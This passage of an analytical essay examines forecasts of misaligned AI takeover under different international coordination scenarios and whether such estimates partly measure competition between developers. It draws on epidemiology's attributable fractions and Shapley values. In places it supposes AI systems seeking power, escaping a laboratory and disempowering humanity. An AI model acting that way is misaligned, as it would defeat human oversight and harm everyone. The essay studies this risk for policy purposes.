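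The total isn't very sensitive to the weights. Suppose Plan A falls to 3% and Plan D rises to 50%, while the others stay within the authors' ranges (8% for B, 14% for C+ and 15% for C). The total is then 65%. If Plan A rises to 15% and Plan D falls to 25%, with 15% for B, 20% for C+ and 15% for C, the total is 56%. The second forecast makes a treaty five times as likely as the first does and an all-out race half as likely, but its total is only nine points lower. Lifland's risks for Plans B, C+ and C are all between 50% and 60%, so moving probability out of Plan D lowers the total much only if it goes to Plan A.

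The risk assigned to the race affects the total more than the weights do. Under somewhat looser assumptions than those in the table, Kokotajlo puts the risk of takeover in Plan D at 90% and Greenblatt puts it at 45%. With the first set of weights, replacing Lifland's 75% with Kokotajlo's figure raises the total to 67%, while using Greenblatt's lowers it to 49%. This 18-point difference is twice the change produced by switching weights.

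### Same race, different forecasts

Disagreements within one regime are informative because the amount of competition is roughly fixed. The authors of *AI 2040* all judged the same story about Plan C. In it, the leading American developer pauses briefly, competitors catch up, and the companies go back to automating AI research after telling the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and stay ahead of China. Hamamoto gives their odds of a misaligned takeover:

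| Author | Takeover risk in the Plan C story |
|---|---|
| Larsen, Kokotajlo | roughly 70% |
| Lifland, Dean | about 50% |
| Halstead | about a third |
| Greenblatt | about 20% |

These six people worked together on the scenario and share most of its assumptions, but their estimates differ by as much as 50 points. Hardly any of that gap can come from disagreement about whether states will sign a treaty, since in the scenario they don't. Some of it may come from different views of how well the companies would use their safety budget. The rest is probably technical disagreement about how hard alignment is and how much AI systems can help with it.

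In Lifland's table, the risk is 47 points lower under the verified slowdown than under the race. So, at least in this small group, the estimate depends about as much on the forecaster as on the regime. That counts against the idea that takeover estimates are mainly forecasts of competition. It also shows that any single row of the table is weak evidence, because every risk in it is one person's judgement.

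Lifland gives Plan D a 25% chance of avoiding takeover, none of which depends on an agreement. Even without a ban, progress might stall before AI systems become dangerous, the systems might turn out to have harmless aims, or people might detect the dangerous ones and disable them. Someone who is certain that no ban will happen still has to judge how likely each of these is.

### A halt that might collapse

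The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, wants a stricter agreement than Plan A. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe. The restrictions would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk, and the proposal sets no date for that.

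MIRI's researchers compared a halt to frontier AI development with three other possible futures and consider it the most credible way to avoid human extinction. They want governments to build an "off switch" in advance, meaning the ability to monitor this development and restrict it if necessary. A government could support this without sharing MIRI's view of alignment, because the same powers would help against terrorism and international instability.

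*AI 2040* includes a halt as Plan S. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project announcement, one author calls it a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. They still prefer Plan A because they expect a halt to collapse within a decade or so. The race would then resume with less progress on alignment, because researchers would have had only weaker systems to study during the halt.

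By Lifland's numbers, whether the halt is safer than Plan A depends on how likely it is to collapse. If the halt carries no risk while it holds, and the race after a collapse is as dangerous as Plan D, the takeover risk is 75% of the probability of collapse. A 20% chance of collapse gives a 15% risk, which is much better than Plan A, while a 60% chance gives a 45% risk, which is much worse. The two plans are equally dangerous when the chance of collapse is about 37%. A forecaster who thinks alignment is harder than Lifland does should raise the risk of both Plan A and the race, and could then prefer the halt to Plan A even if it were more likely to collapse.

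*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) describes a joint regulatory regime as the plan's linchpin. Hamamoto reports that Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, thinks the greatest danger is going too slowly and having the deal fall apart. His examples show that arms control has a mixed record. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before the last one expired in 2026, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A's deal would also need to last, because the plan requires more than ten years of cooperation.

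Better algorithms could also defeat an agreement. One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement argues that researchers will probably discover a method that can produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which inspecting giant data centres won't help. The commenter would therefore restrict what researchers can tell one another. Another replies that Plan A includes significant efforts to slow this kind of progress. A third points out that if the American and Chinese governments shared such a method in secret, each could run it without the other's knowledge. The agreement would then last only if both feared misalignment enough to hold back without being monitored.

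### What else changes with the regime

Plan B is the most hostile of the five plans in Lifland's table, since the United States attacks Chinese AI projects and the conflict may escalate to war. Yet its takeover risk is 50%, lower than for Plan C, in which nobody attacks anyone, so the table doesn't rank the plans strictly by competition. Lifland's estimate is lower for Plan B because sabotage provides extra time. It doesn't count war as a misaligned takeover, but war would be a separate disaster, which is partly why the authors consider Plan B significantly worse than Plan A.

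Going from Plan D to Plan C lengthens the dangerous period by only about five weeks, but the risk falls by 15 percentage points. Most of that drop must come from what the leading developer does with its lead, and from the sort of developer that would be willing to use it, rather than from the extra time.

The difference in effort is largest between Plans A and D. The supplement assumes that researchers put a million years of work into safety under Plan A and 200 years under Plan D, and that safety work gets about 200,000 times as much computing power under Plan A as under Plan D. Ending a race wouldn't supply these resources by itself, since a monopolist in a hurry might still hire very few safety researchers.

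The plans also begin in early 2029, which may be too late. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he thought AI companies were as likely as not to have fully automated their research by the end of 2028. If he is right, there is about an even chance that the most dangerous period will have started before any government chooses a plan.

Finally, a world that reaches an agreement may be safer for reasons other than the agreement. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario is deliberately a bit optimistic about the government's choices. A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement made a related objection, that the scenario assumes political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. Such leaders would probably regulate AI more sensibly even if talks with China failed.

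The next table uses invented numbers for two equally likely worlds to show how this can mislead.

| | Capable governments | Weak governments |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an agreement | 18% | 2% |
| Takeover risk with an agreement | 20% | 60% |
| Takeover risk without one | 60% | 90% |

An agreement lowers the risk by 40 percentage points under capable governments and by 30 under weak ones. Nine in ten agreements happen under capable governments, so the average risk is 24% in worlds with an agreement, compared with 76% in worlds without one. Someone who compared the two averages would conclude that an agreement lowers the risk by 52 points, which is more than it does under either kind of government.

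The error can also go the other way. Governments might agree to slow down only after a frightening incident, and such incidents are more likely if alignment is hard. Worlds with an agreement would then be unusually dangerous, and comparing them with worlds without one would make the agreement look less useful than it was.

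## How much of a takeover estimate can be credited to competition

Many takeover estimates would be lower in a world without a race, and it is tempting to conclude that such a number partly measures competition. Krueger's view that most AI risk is structural points in this direction, but his post gives no step-by-step argument. One version would be:

1. A takeover estimate depends on structural causes, such as rivalry between developers and weak coordination between states.
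2. Without those causes, the estimate would fall sharply.
3. If a number would fall sharply without some cause, it is an estimate of that cause.
4. Takeover estimates are therefore partly estimates of structural risk.

If this relabelling argument works, some of the probability that forecasters assign to "misaligned takeover" belongs under "structural risk", even though their predictions of what will happen stay the same.

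### Testing the premises

The first premise holds for Carlsmith, but some of the structural forces he cites, such as liability law, lower his estimate, so removing all structural forces at once might raise it. The argument works better if it removes only one named cause, and the obvious choice is a race between developers.

The second premise is true of only some forecasters. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo both put the risk several times higher in an all-out race than under a working international slowdown. A forecaster who considered alignment nearly impossible might put it at 95% with a race and 90% without one. How much the risk falls also depends on what replaces the race. One company rushing to earn money might be almost as dangerous as several rivals, while a patient international project might be far safer.

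The third premise is the weak one. House fires need oxygen, but a fire brigade that forecasts 300 fires next year is not estimating oxygen. Restricting the premise to causes that people can change would not fix it. Road deaths would fall sharply if nobody drove drunk, or if no car could go faster than 50 kilometres an hour, so the restricted premise would make the same forecast of road deaths an estimate of drunk driving and equally an estimate of speeding.

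### Shares that exceed 100%

Takeover estimates have the same problem. Here are four invented probabilities of takeover from one forecaster.

| | Developers race | No race |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment is hard** | 40% | 10% |
| **Alignment is easy** | 5% | 1% |

Suppose that alignment is hard and developers are racing, so the risk of takeover is 40%. Ending the race would lower the risk to 10%, which removes 75% of it. Making alignment easy instead would lower the risk to 5%, which removes 87.5%. These percentages add up to 162.5%, so they can't be separate shares of the risk. By the third premise, the 40% is an estimate of racing, but the same reasoning makes it even more an estimate of technical difficulty.

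The arithmetic is correct, and the total exceeds 100% because the causes interact. Suppose alignment is hard and developers race in a thousand futures, and 400 of those futures end in takeover. If there are no futures in which either cause would have been enough without the other, the 400 divide as follows.

| What the takeover needed | Number of futures |
|---|---|
| Neither the race nor the difficulty | 10 |
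| The race only | 40 |
| The difficulty only | 90 |
| Both | 260 |

Ending the race would prevent 300 takeovers (40 + 260), and making alignment easy would prevent 350 (90 + 260). The 260 takeovers that needed both causes count towards both shares.

Epidemiologists have argued about such shares for decades. They call the proportion of cases that would not have happened without some exposure its attributable fraction. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give a hypothetical rate of 12 cases of head and neck cancer a year per 100,000 people who both smoke and drink. The rate would be 3 if they didn't smoke and 4 if they didn't drink, so smoking accounts for 75% of the cases and alcohol for 67%. They point out that the sum of such fractions has no upper limit. *The causal pie model* illustrates this with a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a switch,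 a power grid and a power source. Each is fully responsible for the light, so their shares add up to 500%.

The same could be true of the three underlying causes on Carlsmith's list: the difficulty of alignment, the incentives to deploy, and the number of actors able to take the risk. If fixing any one of them were always enough to prevent a takeover, each would account for 100% of the takeover risk, and the three shares would add up to 300%.

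One cancer can have several causes, so the shares of cancer attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100%. According to Rothman and Greenland, critics of a 1970s estimate overlooked this. Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health had proposed that exposures at work might account for as much as 40% of cancer. The critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and replied that much less than 40% was left for work. It would be the same mistake to argue that competition can account for at most 12.5% of takeover risk because technical difficulty accounts for 87.5%.

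Experts make this mistake too. *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017) describes a famous 1981 table by Richard Doll and Richard Peto on the causes of cancer deaths in the United States. Their best estimates happened to add up to 97%, and many readers took the table as a complete division of the blame. When Peto published nearly the same figures in 1985, he added a line giving the total as "200 or more".

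### A gene and a diet

Phenylketonuria is an inherited disease that can cause severe intellectual disability. The disability requires both a genetic fault and a diet with ordinary amounts of phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. Either one alone does little or no harm. The disability can therefore be attributed 100% to genes and 100% to environment, so the share attributed to a cause may be a poor guide to the remedy.

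Most people think of phenylketonuria as a genetic disease. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, explain that almost everyone eats the diet that triggers it, while only a few people have the genetic fault. Genes therefore explain nearly all the variation in who becomes ill, although doctors prevent the illness by changing the diet. Geoffrey Rose, whom Krieger quotes, similarly argued that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

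A race that includes every leading developer could go unnoticed in the same way. Forecasters who all take the race for granted will argue about the technology, because that is what they disagree on. For example, different views on engineering might explain most of the gap between Lifland's and Carlsmith's estimates, but that would not show that engineering accounts for most of the risk.

Krieger quotes a thought experiment in which somebody exposes a whole population to a chemical that doubles the rate of every cancer. Half of all cases would then depend on the chemical, but it would explain none of the differences between types of cancer. Similarly, if a race doubled every forecaster's estimate, half of each estimate would depend on the race. But the race would explain none of the forecasters' disagreement, because the ratios between their estimates would stay the same.

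People may also disagree about the main cause because they are comparing different things. Rothman and Greenland describe yellow shanks, a trait that appears only when certain chickens eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. A second farmer keeps only the susceptible breed, feeds some of the birds white corn and concludes that diet causes the trait. Similarly, an engineer who takes the race as given and compares alignment methods may see the methods as the main cause, while a diplomat who takes today's methods as given and compares treaties may see the race as the main cause.

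### Dividing the credit

Making the shares add up to 100% requires a rule for dividing credit for the 260 futures that needed both causes. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's winnings among its members. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* defines it as a member's average contribution over every order in which the members could join.

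In the invented example, the risk is 40% with both causes and 1% with neither, which leaves 39 percentage points to divide between the race and the difficulty. The two causes can be added in either order.

| Order | Added by the race | Added by the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Race first | 1% to 5%: 4 points | 5% to 40%: 35 points |
| Difficulty first | 10% to 40%: 30 points | 1% to 10%: 9 points |
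| Average | 17 points | 22 points |

With two causes, the rule splits the 260 shared futures equally, so the race gets 17 of the 39 points (44%) and the difficulty gets 22 (56%).

Epidemiologists use the same procedure. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, remove risk factors for stroke one at a time, record how much each removal lowers the number of cases, and average the results over different orders of removal.

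The Shapley value is fair in a limited sense. Causes that contribute equally get equal shares, a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing, and the shares add up to the total. But the result depends on choices that have little to do with AI.

One of these is how many causes to list. Suppose the race stops if either companies or states drop out, and the forecaster lists "companies race" and "states race" separately. The four probabilities in the original table stay the same, but the Shapley value now gives each kind of racing 10.7 points and the difficulty 17.7. Together, the two kinds of racing get 21.3 points, up from 17, and now get more credit than the difficulty, even though the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed. The difficulty adds 35 points when it joins last, and it loses credit because it now does so in a third of the orders instead of half.

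Removing one cause may also change the other. Ferguson and colleagues warn that a calculation treating diet and blood pressure as separate causes can be wrong, because a better diet also lowers blood pressure. Ending a race might similarly make alignment easier, because developers would have time to choose designs that are simpler to control. If that happened in a third of cases, ending the race would lower the hypothetical risk from 40% to 7% (two thirds of 10% plus one third of 1%) instead of to 10%.

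The calculation also requires a probability for every combination of causes, so dividing a takeover estimate among five causes (demand, externalities, rivalry, the number of actors and technical difficulty) would require 32 conditional probabilities. Ferguson and colleagues could estimate theirs from an international study of stroke patients, but a forecaster has no such data and would have to estimate each one by judgment.

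*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes another rule, "causal pie weights", which gives each combination of causes its own share. Dividing the 400 invented takeovers in a similar way would credit 10% to the race alone, 22.5% to the difficulty alone and 65% to the two together, leaving 2.5% that needed neither.

The race accounts for 75%, 44% or 10% of the same forecaster's risk estimate, depending on the question. The 75% applies to a government deciding whether to end the race while alignment remains hard. The 10% is the share of takeovers that depend on the race but not on alignment being hard. The 44% is a compromise that doesn't correspond to any particular decision, though it may be useful to someone who has to apportion blame.

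The 75% figure may understate how often the race is a cause of takeover. Rothman and Greenland count something as a cause of a disease if, without it, the disease would have occurred later or not at all. In 100 of the 400 futures, takeover would have happened without a race, but the race may have brought it forward by several years. The race could therefore be a cause of all 400 takeovers, although ending it would prevent only 300.

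### What Carlsmith's appendix implies

Carlsmith published no estimate for a world without a race, but the three-premise version of his argument in an appendix gives some indication of how much one structural assumption affects his estimate.

In the six-premise version, he gives 40% to the claim that aligned systems will be much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones. That figure assumes strong incentives to build APS systems, which he considers 80% likely. In the shorter version he drops this assumption and gives the claim 35%. The 35% should be an average over futures with and without strong incentives. If *x* is his credence in the claim when the incentives are absent, then

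35% = 80% × 40% + 20% × *x*

35% = 32% + 20% × *x*

*x* = 3% ÷ 20% = 15%

On this calculation, Carlsmith's credence in the claim is 40% with strong incentives and 15% without them. Strong incentives would then account for 25 of the 40 percentage points, or 62.5%.

But a small change in either of his figures makes a large difference to the result, because the calculation divides by 20%.

| Credence without assuming incentives | Credence with incentives | Implied credence where incentives are absent |
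|---|---|---|
| 34% | 40% | 10% |
| 35% | 40% | 15% |
| 36% | 40% | 20% |
| 35% | 39% | 19% |
| 35% | 41% | 11% |

All of Carlsmith's credences are multiples of five, so he probably rounded them. If his 35% could stand for anything from 32.5% to 37.5%, the implied credence could be anywhere from 2.5% to 27.5%. He says he lowered the figure on purpose, so incentives make some difference, but if he rounded the 40% as well, both numbers could be close to 37.5% and the difference close to zero. The appendix therefore establishes the direction of the effect but hardly anything about its size.

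Extending the calculation to the risk of catastrophe makes this obvious. If APS systems are feasible, the shorter argument gives a risk of 35% × 20% = 7%, and the original argument gives 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 7.9%. The original figure covers only futures with strong incentives. The shorter argument also covers futures without them, so its figure should be at least as high. Subtracting the original figure from the shorter argument's would give futures without strong incentives a negative risk, which is impossible.

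Even exact numbers would not reveal the effect of rivalry, because the "incentives" in this calculation are demand, which a monopolist would feel too.

The drop from 40% to 15% also doesn't measure what a law or treaty could achieve. In most of Carlsmith's futures without strong incentives, misaligned APS systems are unattractive because simpler systems can do the work. A treaty would have to restrain developers in a world where APS systems are extremely useful, which is much harder.

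### The case against a new label

One reply to the relabelling argument is that some risk remains even with the best coordination. The hypothetical forecaster still gives takeover a 10% chance if alignment is hard and nobody races. A patient developer can misread its test results, and a system can escape from a laboratory before anyone decides to release it. Calling all of the risk structural would hide these cases, which need technical remedies.

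A related reply is that competition adds little to the risk if alignment is extremely hard. A forecaster who puts the risk at 95% with a race and 90% without one thinks even a single careful builder will probably fail. Ending the race would remove only about 5% of the risk, so the race matters least to the most worried forecaster. The same takeover would count as three-quarters structural for the first forecaster and one-twentieth structural for this one. The structural category is a poor basis for comparing estimates because what it includes depends so much on the forecaster.

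However, a defender of relabelling could answer that extreme difficulty makes one kind of coordination more important. If careful builders fail too, the only safe policy is for nobody to build the system, and everyone able to build it would have to agree to that. "Without a race" can mean one careful project or no project at all, and the second might lower the risk from 95% to nearly zero. This answer is correct, but here again the structural share depends on which alternative is used for comparison.

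The best reply is that "misaligned takeover" describes an outcome, whatever its cause. A doctor who writes "lung cancer" on a death certificate is not denying that the patient smoked. Public health officials need to know how many people die of lung cancer and how many of those deaths tobacco causes. They would gain nothing by renaming three-quarters of the cases "tobacco deaths" and calling only the rest "lung cancer".

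Defining takeover by what happens also makes practical sense, because people's defences against a power-seeking system would be much the same whether a reckless race or an honest mistake led a developer to deploy it. Either way, they would face an intelligent opponent. Carlsmith contrasts misaligned systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

### A hidden policy variable

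The relabelling argument fails as it stands, but replacing its third premise produces a better argument. If removing some cause would sharply lower an estimate, anyone who quotes the estimate is also making an assumption about that cause. So anyone who quotes a takeover estimate should also state how much coordination they are assuming, especially if governments will use the estimate to decide how much to coordinate.

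If an adviser tells a minister that the risk of takeover is 40%, the minister may conclude that the danger comes from the technology itself and that only engineers can reduce it. An adviser with the same beliefs could instead say "40% if the race continues and 10% if it stops", which would show the minister that the government has a choice to make about the race.

Leaving out the condition can help bring about the race that the forecast assumes. A minister who thinks the technology will be dangerous whatever the government does may decide that the country should at least get it first. But the 40% estimate was already based on the assumption that governments would reason this way. If the minister's country is one of two in the race, the estimate is in large part a forecast of that country's own decision.

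This is the strongest point in favour of the relabellers, and phenylketonuria supports it. A doctor who said only that the disease is genetic would be right but would leave out the treatment, which is a change of diet. Pearce and Vandenbroucke recommend keeping both causes in view while distinguishing those that people can change (at present, the diet) from those they can't (the genes).

The comparison is less favourable to the relabellers in one respect, because research can make alignment easier in practice, even if nothing can change how hard the underlying problem is. An estimate that doesn't state its assumptions about research therefore also omits something policy can change. A forecaster who quotes the 40% should state both conditions, that alignment is hard and that developers are racing.

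Stating both also shows which news should change the estimate. Suppose the invented forecaster expects a race and thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. The overall estimate is then 22.5%, halfway between 40% and 5%. An agreement that reliably ended the race would lower it to 5.5%, and a discovery that alignment is easy would lower it to 5%. This forecaster should therefore follow diplomacy about as closely as laboratory results, however the estimate is labelled.

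### Counting each takeover once

Labels matter more when someone divides the total risk from AI among several categories, for instance to decide how to spend a research budget. Each possible catastrophe then has to be counted in only one category, or the total will be too high.

Carlsmith decides what to count by what happens, whatever the cause. In a footnote, he excludes futures in which AI gives power to the wrong people and futures in which misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe without seeking power. Dependence on obedient AI would not count either. But a takeover that results from a race counts in full.

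Some cases are harder to classify. Carlsmith imagines people sharing power with a misaligned system because they can't defeat it, or won't accept what defeating it would take. This isn't yet a takeover, because humanity has not been disempowered. But he doubts the arrangement would be stable, since the system would still have reasons to gain more power, so a forecaster has to choose a date at which to classify the outcome.

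Disease statistics show both the value and the danger of counting this way. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research*, examines the Global Burden of Disease Study, which assigns each death to exactly one cause. If someone dies with both HIV and tuberculosis, the study assigns the death to HIV. This makes the totals add up, but nearly all the listed causes are diseases and injuries, not the factors behind them, such as smoking and poverty. Wang argues that a government that funds research in proportion to these figures will spend too much on biomedical research and too little on public health.

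An AI budget could go wrong in the same way. The table below gives invented risks for one forecaster, assuming that at most one of the four catastrophes happens.

| Outcome | Risk now | If the race ended | If researchers solved alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Catastrophic war between states using AI | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Permanent dictatorship by people who control AI | 3% | 2% | 4% |
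| Irreversible dependence on obedient AI | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Total | 18% | 9% | 10% |

The last outcome is structural and has its own row. Structural causes appear in the third column, which shows how much each outcome depends on the race. Adding a fifth row for "racing", with the 9 points that ending the race would remove, would raise the total from 18% to 27% by counting those catastrophes twice.

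Relabelling avoids this mistake but causes another. If the forecaster moves the 6 points of takeover risk that depend on the race into a row for structural risk, the total is still 18%, but the takeover row shows only 4%. A funder might infer that solving alignment could remove at most 4 points of takeover risk, when it would remove 9. The opposite mistake, which resembles the one Wang describes, is to see 10% beside "misaligned takeover" and give all the money to engineers, even though ending the race would remove 6 of those points and also lower the other three risks.

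Wang's lung cancer example has the same pattern. A new drug for lung cancer would help only people with that disease, while a tobacco tax would also prevent other cancers and heart disease. A table that sorts deaths by disease makes the drug look like the natural response and has no row for the tax. The tax might still be the better investment, and so might an agreement between AI developers. To judge that, a funder would need to compare each remedy's cost and chance of success, and neither table contains those figures.
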